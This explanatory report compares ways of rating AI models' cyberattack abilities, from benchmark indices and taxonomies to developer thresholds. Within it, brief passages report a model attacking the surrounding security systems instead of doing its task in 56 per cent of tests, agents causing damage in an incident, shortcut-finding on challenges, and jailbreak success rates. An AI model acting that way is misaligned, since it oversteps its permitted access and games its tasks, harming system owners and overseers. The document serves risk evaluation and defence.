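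A sum can therefore count one improvement several times. Suppose one extra level of reasoning also raises autonomy and tool use by half a level each. The sum rises by 2, so reasoning has twice the influence that its equal weight suggests. This is reasonable if longer unaided work and better tool choice each add to the danger, but misleading if the evaluator presents the three grades as independent evidence. Grading all three axes from the same logs makes the grades even less independent, because one unlucky run can lower them all.

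Some arithmetic shows how much three correlated grades have in common. If each pair has correlation c, and the grades have equal variance, the largest single component accounts for this share of the total variance:

share = (1 + 2c) / 3

If the three grades are uncorrelated, the share is a third. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between general AI benchmarks. If the grades were that closely correlated, the share would be 82 per cent. Almost any weighted sum would then rank most systems in a similar order, except those with uneven grades, such as A.

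The true correlation between the axes could well be lower. *Safety, or Just Capability* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.60 between 20 models' scores on knowledge tests and their success on a benchmark that requires tool use. That leaves nearly two-thirds of the variation in rank unexplained. Epoch AI also warns that comparing models from very different years inflates correlations. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on nearly any test, even if the abilities behind the tests are only weakly related.

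### One general factor or several

Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few hidden abilities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, applied it to a public leaderboard. The main analysis used 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass marks in advance.

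When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variance that the benchmarks shared. Only the first passed the standard check, which compares each factor with what random data of the same size would produce. The four work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. The average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variance in the work benchmarks, and three factors explained 81 per cent. This small improvement was unlikely to be due to chance with the linear methods that fitted best, but three factors predicted worse than the average with methods based on decision trees. Three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks on average. So the scores contain more than one kind of information, but the extra information is not specifically about tools or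 long tasks.

Models' release dates accounted for about half the variation in their scores on the general factor. Adjusting every benchmark for release date lowered the factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the uncertainty in that drop is too large to rule out no change.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Its data came from the same leaderboard operator as Zhu's, so it confirms Zhu's result less strongly than independent data would. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an older analysis of 29 models that instead found separate but correlated factors for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning.

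Two other analyses give more support to a separate ability for long tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one general component that explained about half the variance and a much smaller second one. Models high on the second component, most of them Anthropic's Claude models, were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The second component was only borderline significant, but it is relevant to why abilities rise together. They may do so because one underlying ability drives them all, or because developers train for everything at once. If the second explanation is right, a developer who trains a model mainly for hacking could produce a very uneven system like A.

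*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) fitted four abilities to a large table of benchmark scores, one of which mainly reflected performance on long agent tasks. The four abilities predicted missing scores much better than a single index did. Part of this advantage may come from separating people from models, because the table also included human test-takers. They find abstract puzzles easy and specialist science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. Only 6 per cent of the table had scores, and the analysis needed added assumptions about which people and models should rank higher before it settled on one set of axes.

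The same analysis compared different ways of combining abilities, and a weighted sum worked best. Multiplying them never produced a stable answer, perhaps because the data were sparse rather than because the idea is flawed. This is weak evidence for adding abilities when predicting benchmark scores, and it provides little evidence about attacks on real networks.

### Data that would settle the question

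None of these studies grades hacking agents on autonomy, reasoning and tool use. To find out whether the three axes carry more information than one general factor, evaluators would need several separate tests for each axis and results from dozens of models released at about the same time. With only one test per axis, they could not separate a model's ability from the peculiarities of the test.

Zhu proposes two checks that would suit these data. The structural check is whether a separate factor appears after adjusting scores for release date. The predictive check is whether several factors predict results on a held-out test better than one average does. A benchmark that passes both measures a new ability, and one that passes neither mostly measures general progress. For attack ratings, the held-out result should be something the grades are meant to predict, such as progress through a cyber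 range that was not used in the grading.

Experiments that change one property would also help, because correlations between models can't show causation. In the Shanghai laboratory's tests, turning on Qwen-3-32B's thinking raised its CTF score but lowered its score on GAIA, which depends more on tools. One model is not much evidence, but the result suggests that tool use can get worse as reasoning improves.

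### Keeping a profile

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents from 0 to 5 on four properties and presents the grades as an "agentic profile" without adding them up. The properties are autonomy (the ability to act without outside direction), efficacy (how much an agent can affect its environment), goal complexity (how well it can break down and pursue difficult goals) and generality (the range of tasks it can handle).

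| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Adding the grades would put Waymo first with 14 and Claude second with 13. These totals don't show that the car can injure someone directly but only drives, while Claude can attempt many kinds of work. Under the "better on every axis" rule, only three of the six pairs have a clear order: Claude ranks above ChatGPT and AlphaGo, and Waymo ranks above AlphaGo. With a profile, the reader judges the other three pairs.

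Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep the properties separate because each requires different oversight. High autonomy may need continuous monitoring, and complex goals make it harder to check whether an agent is doing what its owner wants. Like any other grade, a profile applies only to a particular set-up.

Even this design combines some grades. Efficacy comes from a table of how strongly an agent can act and where it acts. Agents that can only observe always get 0. For other agents, the table is equivalent to scoring power as 1 (constrained), 2 (intermediate) or 3 (comprehensive), scoring the environment as 1 (simulated), 2 (human-mediated) or 3 (physical), then adding the two scores and subtracting 1. Constrained power in the physical world therefore gets the same efficacy grade as intermediate power exercised through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say these weights may need adjusting.

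The profile would also need changes before it could rate attackers. It covers tool use mainly under efficacy and reasoning mainly under goal complexity, so neither has its own axis. A company's live network does not clearly belong to any of the three environments, because an agent can damage it without a human intermediary or a physical body.

### The Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen Hamilton takes the opposite approach and combines two scores into one number, the Cyber Weapon Index:

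CWI = (VRS + KCAS) / 2

The Vulnerability Research Score (VRS) measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software without its source code. One test uses a small program with a planted flaw, and the other uses a large library with a real, previously unseen flaw. The Kill Chain Attainment Score (KCAS) measures how far a model gets through a seven-stage attack on a live, defended network, with and without stolen login details. Testers check its progress against network and security logs. Each score probably depends on autonomy, reasoning and tool use together, so the index combines results rather than the three properties.

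The first edition ranked 18 models. Two of them tied in much the same way as systems A and B:

| Model | VRS | KCAS | CWI | Product | Lower score | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | 1,120 | 20 | Final objective |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 1,444 | 38 | Lateral movement |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 34 | 17 | 0 | 0 | Initial access |

A criminal who already has a stolen password might prefer Muse Spark, which sometimes took full control of the network. A group looking for unknown flaws might prefer Kimi K3. The average gives flaw-finding and progress through a network equal weight, but neither attacker has reason to value them equally. Multiplying the grades would underrate DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because a model that can break into a network is still dangerous even if it finds no new flaws.

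Across all 18 models, the two published scores have a correlation of about 0.87, but this is weak evidence that one number is enough. The correlation depends heavily on Claude Mythos, which is far ahead on both scores, and on eight weak models with a VRS of zero. Among the nine models in between, it is only about 0.3. A narrower range of scores would lower the correlation anyway, and nine models are very few, but a buyer or regulator would most need separate scores for these models.

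By 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) had expanded the index to 30 models using the same formula, and Claude Opus 5 ranked first. Some models now refuse to carry out attacks unless the tester has special authorisation, though they may still help find flaws. If a refusal counts as zero for execution, such a model cannot score above 50, however capable it is. Its score would then reflect both its ability and the developer's restrictions, and would understate the threat from anyone who could get around them.

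The tests give models no extra scaffold, so the index doesn't measure what a model can do with one. Booz Allen Hamilton reports that Claude Sonnet with an attack scaffold rivalled Claude Mythos. Claude Sonnet 5, the only Sonnet model in the first ranking, scored 13, compared with 80 for Mythos.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the threat looking serious, because it sells cyber services and technology to governments and, in its report, recommends more spending on the kinds of defence it works on. The checks against network logs make the results more credible, but the firm still chose the tests and the equal weights. Readers can apply a different rule because the firm publishes both scores, though its description of the method omits how many points each stage of the attack earns.

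## Rating by cyber skill or attack stage instead

Booz Allen Hamilton's index grades what a model achieves in an attack rather than its general abilities. Other organisations have built more detailed schemes on the same principle, some sorting results by cyber skill, such as writing an exploit, and others by the stage of the attack. These grades are often easier to act on. If a bank learns that AI agents have become good at guessing passwords, it knows what to fix, which it wouldn't know from learning that an agent has reached level 3 in reasoning.

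### Irregular's taxonomy

Irregular designed its taxonomy to cover what a model can do in practice, as opposed to what it knows. It has three categories:

- **Capabilities** are things an attacker does to reach a goal. Two examples are operational security, which means staying hidden during and after an operation, and "infection vectors", which covers ways into a system, from exploiting software flaws to tricking employees. The other three are reconnaissance, writing malware and tools, and using tools.
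- **Domains** are the settings in which an attacker applies these capabilities. Examples include attacks on mobile phones and supply-chain operations, where the attacker hides a backdoor in software that the target uses.
- **Strengths** are rare advantages that let an attacker hit far more targets or break into well-protected ones. Examples include breaking common encryption methods and having access to a major software company's internal documents.

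The same capability can involve different tasks in different domains. Before an attack, reconnaissance might mean finding out who works for a company and which of its servers can be reached from the internet. After a break-in, it might mean mapping the internal network from captured traffic. A model could do the first well and the second badly, so a single grade for reconnaissance would be misleading.

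Testing a taxonomy this detailed takes many exercises. Irregular lists five capabilities and gives four examples of domains, which makes 20 combinations before anyone divides the capabilities into narrower skills. A set of 50 exercises would provide only two or three for each combination.

Some of the strengths, such as access to a company's internal documents, also lie outside the model. Testers can't tell from examining the AI whether an attacker has stolen or been given such documents, but they could give some to the model and measure how much they help.

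### Can a cyber rating leave out planning?

The taxonomy includes tool use but leaves out reasoning, planning and orchestration (coordinating the parts of an operation) because they are not unique to cybersecurity. Irregular acknowledges that weakness in these areas commonly limits AI systems, and it monitors these abilities during its tests.

Irregular makes a similar case for leaving out general coding ability. If a list of cyber skills includes coding because it helps with hacking, it is hard to know where to stop, since good English helps too. Cyber exercises also test coding indirectly. For example, an agent given a huge recording of network traffic will probably have to write a program to search it.

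This is a reasonable way to decide what belongs on a list of cyber skills, but the resulting list is a poor guide on its own to whether an agent can complete an attack. Suppose an attack takes five skills, and an agent succeeds at each 90 per cent of the time when tested on it separately. If the results are independent, the agent has a 59 per cent chance of getting all five right (0.9⁵). In a real attack, the agent also has to choose its next steps itself. If it must do so four times, and chooses well 70 per cent of the time, its chance falls to 14 per cent (0.59 × 0.7⁴).

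According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that each tested an individual task, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw, but none of 13 new challenges that required a whole attack, such as breaking into one machine, exploring the network and then breaking into another. Poor planning may not be the only reason, because Google also made the new challenges harder and more realistic. Still, a rating based only on the first set would have placed the model near the top of the scale.

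Other results from that year suggest that planning was an important part of the problem. Campus Technology's *Research* (2025) quotes Brian Singer of Carnegie Mellon University, who found that language models came close to being usable in real attacks once researchers gave them a system for planning and carrying out the steps. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), written with Pattern Labs (now Irregular), reports that Claude Opus 4 had become much better at changing its approach when one failed. Neither improvement would fit under any of the five capabilities.

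Irregular itself now tests more than separate skills, as in SOLVE+ and FrontierCyber. Its *CyScenarioBench* criticises benchmarks made of isolated tasks because they miss the uncertainty of real campaigns and how one step depends on another. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* goes further than the original taxonomy by treating agency, tool use and reasoning as a necessary part of any risk assessment.

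A tester can therefore leave planning off a list of cyber skills, as long as they also run whole attacks and report how well the agent planned them. Otherwise, a failed attack is hard to interpret. An agent that never reaches the second machine may not know how to move through a network, or it may know how but have forgotten that reaching that machine was the goal.

### Google DeepMind's attack-chain framework

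In March 2025, Google DeepMind published *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), which grades AI by its effect on the cost of an attack. The researchers argue that the main danger is a sharp fall in the cost of attack stages that used to need a lot of time, money or expertise. They compare their method to measuring inflation, but they track the cost of a basket of typical attacks instead of the price of a fixed basket of goods.

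The method has four steps:

1. **Choose typical attacks.** The researchers analysed over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, along with other data on real incidents. They chose seven types of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting communications, zero-day attacks, and two ways of attacking websites (SQL injection and cross-site scripting).
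2. **Find the bottlenecks.** They divided attacks into seven stages and looked for those that cost the attacker most.
3. **Test AI on the bottlenecks.** They selected 50 private challenges from Pattern Labs that tested the skills these stages require. Since the challenges were not public, models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training.
4. **Estimate the savings.** The results should indicate how much cheaper AI could make each stage, and eventually produce a "cost differential score" for each model.

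Most of the 12,000 attempts were relatively mundane. The published examples include looking up known flaws, making fraudulent emails more persuasive and asking for help with scripts. They are useful for learning what attackers want from AI, but an attempt to use AI does not necessarily lead to a successful attack.

To check the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten security experts at Google to estimate the cost of repeating 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The experts had to assume that a Google specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the attack's total cost.

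| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation (preparing the malware or exploit) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery (getting it to the target) | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation (using a flaw to run it) | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation (gaining a lasting foothold) | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control (directing it remotely) | 3 | 6.4% |
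| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 17.6% |

These shares show why the framework concentrates on expensive stages. The saving on a whole attack is:

total saving = sum over all stages of (share of cost × fraction of that cost saved)

If AI halved the cost of weaponisation, an attack with these average shares would become about 18 per cent cheaper. Making installation free would save only 3 per cent. Even if AI made both reconnaissance and weaponisation free, the attacker would still pay about 45 per cent of the original cost.

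The averages depend heavily on individual attacks. Including SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign, raises the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000. For six of the 13 attacks, only one expert made the initial estimate, though a second expert then commented on it.

The stages that take people the most time and effort may also not be the ones that stop an AI agent. Installation takes a human expert little time, but an agent that can't do it will not finish an attack alone. A criminal working with the agent could do that stage by hand with little effort. The framework is therefore better for judging how much AI helps human attackers than for judging what an agent can do by itself.

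### From Gemini 2.0 Flash to the models of 2026

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the 50 challenges. The model could run up to 30 commands on each. It solved 11: both of the basic checks, 4 of 8 easy challenges, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. The researchers judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

The model succeeded on 40 per cent of the challenges in operational security (staying hidden) and 30 per cent in malware development, but only 11 per cent in reconnaissance and 6 per cent in exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that staying hidden was easier because it required fewer long sequences of perfectly written commands. The challenges in some groups may also have happened to be harder than in others. There were only 50 challenges, so the 11 per cent could be one success in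 9 challenges and the 6 per cent one success in 16.

Many of the failures came from weaknesses in general abilities that a list of cyber skills leaves out. The model invented options that its tools didn't have, fell back on generic strategies and got stuck trying small variations of the same idea. Grades for tool use and reasoning would have recorded these problems directly.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. By November 2025, Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11. It found an unintended shortcut in two of those 11, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved both without one.

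Part of the rise from 1 to 11 may come from more generous testing. Google allowed between 10 and 200 attempts per challenge, counted a challenge as solved if one attempt succeeded, and let the agent search the web. With 50 independent attempts, an agent with a 5 per cent chance of success on each would usually solve the challenge. Because the testing was so generous, Gemini 3 Pro's failure on all 13 complete attacks is stronger evidence that it can't carry them out.

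Earlier models could not complete a whole attack, but during 2026 leading models completed AISI's two original cyber ranges and, in Booz Allen Hamilton's tests, a whole attack on a live network. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score of 11 out of 50 therefore doesn't show what current models can do. The method is still useful, but it needs harder challenges.

### MITRE's OCCULT

MITRE published its own framework in February 2025. Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025), in *OCCULT*, wanted to replace all-or-nothing tests with results that cyber security experts could relate to real threats. According to Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*, a tester using OCCULT specifies three things:

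- **The attack skill**, using ATT&CK categories such as lateral movement or stealing login details.
- **The model's role.** It may answer a person's questions, work with an existing attack platform or operate autonomously.
- **The reasoning involved**, which includes planning, understanding the environment, adjusting actions and applying what it has learned to new tasks.

To test lateral movement, for example, a tester could ask the model to explain a technique, let it choose steps for another program to carry out, or give it a command line and tell it to reach the next machine. A model could pass the first test and fail the last, even though all three concern the same attack skill. OCCULT thus includes autonomy and reasoning in a rating based on attack techniques, whereas Irregular's taxonomy leaves reasoning out.

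Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* describes LameHug, malware from the Russian hacking group APT28 that sent written task descriptions to a language model and ran the commands it returned. Gianpaolo Russo of the OCCULT team pointed out that human operators had scripted all the control and the model handled only low-level activities. A list of LameHug's attack techniques would not show how small the model's part was.

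Kouremetis and colleagues built three benchmarks to demonstrate the framework. The best-known result comes from TACTL, a multiple-choice test about attack techniques. Cyber Security News reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 100 per cent on a 30-question version and 91.8 per cent on a longer one, TACTL-183. The two scores differ less than they appear to, because a model with a true success rate of about 90 per cent would get all 30 questions right around 5 per cent of the time.

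DeepSeek-R1 could recognise correct answers about how attackers work on TACTL, which could make it a useful adviser. The test changes details such as usernames and network addresses, so a model can't pass by memorising exact questions. But a model can still rely on remembered facts about the techniques, and it never has to run a command or recover from a mistake. DeepSeek-R1 did much worse on CTFs, which is consistent with these limits of the test.

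The second benchmark tests whether models can do the work of BloodHound, a program that maps possible attack routes through a company's accounts and permissions. Cyber Security News reports that Llama 3.1 405B identified 52.5 per cent of the high-value targets. Its accuracy was 35 per cent on the harder question of which vulnerable users had the most privileges. A hacker who already has BloodHound would gain little from a model at this level.

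In the third benchmark, models act as attackers inside CyberLayer, a simulated network. The OCCULT team can measure how much evidence an agent leaves as well as whether it succeeds. In one scenario, Llama 3.1 70B reached its goal in 8 steps and left 32 traces, while Command R+ took 34 steps and left 200. Llama left 4 traces per step and Command R+ about 6, so Llama left fewer overall mostly because it took fewer steps. An agent that plans better may therefore be harder to detect even if it knows no hiding techniques.

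### One agent under four ratings

To see how these approaches differ, suppose an agent breaks into 9 of 10 practice websites without help. When the testers add ordinary security monitoring, the agent sets off an alarm within minutes almost every time.

| Rating | What it would report | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, reasoning and tool use | High grades on all three, at least for web attacks | How to compare models over time and how closely to supervise the agent |
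| Irregular's taxonomy | Strong infection vectors in the web domain and weak operational security | Which skills to test further and which kinds of misuse to block |
| DeepMind's framework | Large savings when exploiting websites, with little help in keeping hidden access | Where defenders should spend money first |
| OCCULT | Success at web exploitation as an autonomous operator, with many traces left behind | Which techniques to imitate in security exercises and which alarms to improve |

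The three general grades could miss the agent's main weakness, its noisy scans. These might lower its grade for choosing tools, but only if the tester had told it to stay hidden. Many cyber tests could miss this kind of weakness too, because existing benchmarks for attack agents measure what the agents achieve but not how, according to *StealthBench* (2026). *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) similarly found that evaluations often overlooked evasion and the ability to keep long-term access.

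How much poor operational security limits an AI agent depends on the attack. If the agent can copy a customer database in 20 minutes and the company takes two hours to respond to an alarm, the theft succeeds even if the agent is detected. But an agent spying for 60 days would have only about a 0.2 per cent chance of remaining hidden (0.9⁶⁰), even if its chance of being caught each day were just 10 per cent. A low grade for operational security is therefore much more reassuring to a government department worried about spies than to an online shop.

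Ratings by stage make this kind of comparison easier because they fit the way security teams already describe threats. The Frontier Model Forum advises AI companies to list the steps, in order, of each attack they are worried about, using established frameworks such as ATT&CK. It also recommends updating these descriptions regularly as attackers find new uses for AI. Without updates, a stage-based rating will measure outdated attacks.

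General grades are more useful for predicting whether the agent's weakness will last. The testers could tell the agent about the network's alarms, give it a short guide to avoiding them, and repeat the exercise. If it then sets off far fewer alarms, it already had most of the necessary skill, and an attacker could fix the problem with a better prompt. If it understands the guide but keeps forgetting it during long attacks, a model that is better at remembering instructions over long tasks might fix the problem without any extra training in avoiding detection.

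## Using ratings to set limits and estimate harm

After rating a new model, a developer must decide whether to release it, who may use it and which safeguards it needs. Most large developers make these decisions using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability described in advance. The developers commit to extra safeguards for any model that reaches a threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum compares capability thresholds with three alternatives. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. An outcome threshold specifies a disaster, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected company network, and the developer assesses how much the model would contribute to it. A risk threshold limits the likelihood or severity of the harm itself, which is closest to what a regulator cares about but hardest to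 estimate. Capability thresholds are a compromise, and most companies have adopted them.

### The wording of OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit zero-days in many hardened (strongly defended) critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

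Several phrases in these thresholds correspond to autonomy, reasoning or tool use:

| Phrase | Threshold | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| "automating end-to-end cyber operations" | High | Autonomy |
| "without human intervention" | Critical | Autonomy |
| "given only a high level desired goal" | Critical | Autonomy, and the reasoning that turns a goal into a plan |
| "zero-day exploits" | Critical | Reasoning about flaws that nobody has explained |
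| "novel strategies" | Critical | Reasoning |
| "tool-augmented model" | Critical | Tool use |
| "many hardened real world critical systems" | Critical | The targets |

The wording on tool use is the least specific. "Tool-augmented" means that the model has tools, but the term doesn't specify how well the model must use them. However, a model could hardly build a working exploit without using tools well.

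To meet either condition for a Critical rating, a model needs every ability listed in it, so one serious weakness is enough to fail that condition. But the model only has to meet one of the two, so a model that finds zero-days in many systems could be rated Critical even if it navigates company networks poorly. This is sensible, because a skilled attacker could take over once the model has found a way in.

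The three grades are not enough to determine whether a model has reached either threshold, because much also depends on the wording about targets. High and Critical differ partly in whether the targets are "reasonably hardened" or "hardened". Jackson and colleagues criticise company thresholds for using words such as "reasonably", "significant" and "meaningful" without defining them, which leaves companies free to interpret them differently as models improve.

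### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and assessments by experts. It had rated its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

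OpenAI acted immediately, even though "cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than "has reached". It isolated its test environments more strictly and added protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. It also monitored every agent built on Astra and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Waiting for proof would have been risky, because a model can cause damage while its developer is still testing it, as agents other than Astra had done in the Hugging Face incident only weeks earlier.

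OpenAI made its final determination on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three main pieces of evidence:

- **ExploitBench:** this benchmark tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Astra scored 100 per cent.
- **A newer version of ExploitBench:** OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the original material in training. It therefore built an internal version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra got its own code to run much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while producing far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit.
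- **Assessments led by experts:** Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

The perfect score is the weakest evidence of the three for a Critical rating, because ExploitBench covers known flaws and the first Critical condition is about unknown ones. The newer version reduces the problem of remembered answers. The zero-days and the expert-led assessments are the most direct evidence.

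Experts still had to judge whether these results were enough. The threshold requires success against "many" systems, but the published examples cover a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. The threshold also requires success "without human intervention", and OpenAI did not say in its announcement how much the experts guided Astra. Astra also solved none of the hardest FrontierCyber challenges. The Critical rating is still reasonable, because browsers and operating systems are among the most closely studied software, and wrongly rating a model below Critical could do much more damage than wrongly rating it Critical.

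OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September despite its Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity. The company planned to limit advanced cyber work at first to a small group of testers, then extend it to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue access programme. OpenAI's published ExploitBench results reflect that level of access, so they show what the model can do with fewer restrictions than ordinary users face.

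For other users, OpenAI relies partly on training the model to refuse. It tested this with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's rules. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once, and if ten jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, at least one would work 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also has automatic filters and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers high-risk. The refusal rate is therefore only a rough guide to how many attackers would succeed.

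OpenAI also had to guard against harmful actions that no user had requested. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the security systems around them, to see whether they would attack those systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

### How other companies set the limit

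Company thresholds differ in what the model has to do and in whom it has to help. The Frontier Model Forum and Jackson and colleagues reproduced these versions in early 2026:

| Company | What the model must do | Attacker it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not specified |
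| Amazon | Give "material uplift" in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation | Moderately skilled |
| Magic, one of several conditions | Make it at least ten times cheaper to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure | Expert |

Anthropic's threshold covers uplift ("enhance") and autonomy ("automate"). Its examples include chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware and large, hard-to-detect intrusions. Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't mention autonomy, reasoning or tool use. It comes closest to limiting harm directly, but it requires Google to estimate how much harm a given amount of help would cause.

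These differences could lead companies to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a chatbot can guide thousands of beginners through destructive attacks but can't carry out any step itself. It could cross Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's threshold because of the help it provides, but it would not meet OpenAI's Critical conditions, which require the model to work without a person.

The Frontier Model Forum found that most companies' thresholds include a version of two dangers: AI that helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and AI that carries out whole attacks alone. It advises companies to combine evidence from several evaluations, because one result is unlikely to be conclusive. Strong warning signs include finding a new zero-day, writing complex malware and attacking a hardened target independently. The Forum acknowledges that nobody yet knows which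 combination of evidence is enough. OpenAI's use of benchmarks and expert assessments follows this advice, but the company could not have used the advice to decide where to set its threshold.

Companies also need a baseline to compare a model with. Jackson and colleagues warn that many use AI that is already available, which can gradually make a high level of risk seem normal. Suppose a company counts a 50 per cent improvement over existing AI as "significant", and each new model makes attackers 20 per cent more effective than the last one. No model crosses the threshold, but after five models attackers are about 2.5 times as effective as at the start (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49). Comparing attackers who use each model with attackers who have no AI would reveal this increase.

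### A fixed score as a warning line

Numbers could make thresholds less vague. The Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed two numerical warning lines in the 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Models on the safe side of both are in a green zone, where routine deployment with monitoring is acceptable. Models that cross a line may be in a yellow zone and need stronger safeguards before release. The laboratory recommends suspending development or deployment of models in a red zone, but it set no score for that zone because existing benchmarks were not realistic enough. It wanted cybersecurity experts to judge which models belong there.

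The line for help with attacks is a safety score of 0.6 on Cybench, where:

safety score = 1 − share of tasks solved

A lower safety score means a more capable model, so a model crosses the line when it solves more than 40 per cent of the tasks, which means at least 17 of the 40. The best model in the laboratory's 2025 tests solved 10, for a safety score of 0.75. The line for autonomous attacks is a safety score of 0.5 on PACEbench, and the best model on that benchmark was closer to the line, at 0.583. The laboratory placed every model in the green zone for cyber attacks, but added that it could not rule out that frontier models had already crossed into the yellow zone.

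A fixed score is useful only if the test conditions stay the same. The laboratory gave models one run per task. A model with a 20 per cent chance of solving each task would be in the green zone under that rule. With three independent runs per task, it would solve about 49 per cent of the tasks (1 − 0.8³) and enter the yellow zone.

The test itself also has to stay the same. In its 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory added 17 scenarios to PACEbench and changed the weights. The highest PACEbench result fell from 0.417 to 0.335, although the models were newer. Someone who compared only these two numbers would conclude that AI had become less dangerous. Part of the fall came from the new weights. With the published results for each group of tasks, the top model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, would have scored about 0.38 under the old weights:

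new weights: 0.2 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.2 × 0.333 ≈ 0.335

old weights: 0.3 × 0.59 + 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 0.133 + 0.3 × 0.333 ≈ 0.38

Chance can also put a model on the wrong side of the line. If all 40 Cybench tasks were equally hard and independent, a model with a true success rate of 35 per cent would solve 17 or more about one time in five, and one with a true rate of 45 per cent would stay in the green zone about one time in three. A developer could reduce this problem by repeating the test and reporting a range.

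The most important step is to show that the chosen score corresponds to a dangerous ability. The laboratory based its thresholds on its own test results, without working out what a particular attacker would need. A score of 40 per cent could mean solving 16 quick puzzles or a mixture that includes several very hard ones, which would have different implications for real attacks. Frontier models have since saturated Cybench, so the threshold no longer distinguishes between them, though it could still serve as an early warning for smaller models.

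### Arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it stays below a threshold. *Safety case template for frontier AI* calls this an inability argument, because it relies on what the model cannot do even without safeguards. If the model could make an attack possible, it would pass certain tests, so failing them shows that it cannot.

To keep the number of tests manageable, the template recommends starting with the dangerous attacks that need the least sophisticated abilities, because a model that can't help with these probably can't help with harder ones. One test is whether the model lets a technical person without security training perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. This approach assumes that attacks that are easy for people are also easy for AI. When AISI measured time horizons, it found that this is often untrue, so a model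 could fail an "easy" test and still help with an attack that people find harder.

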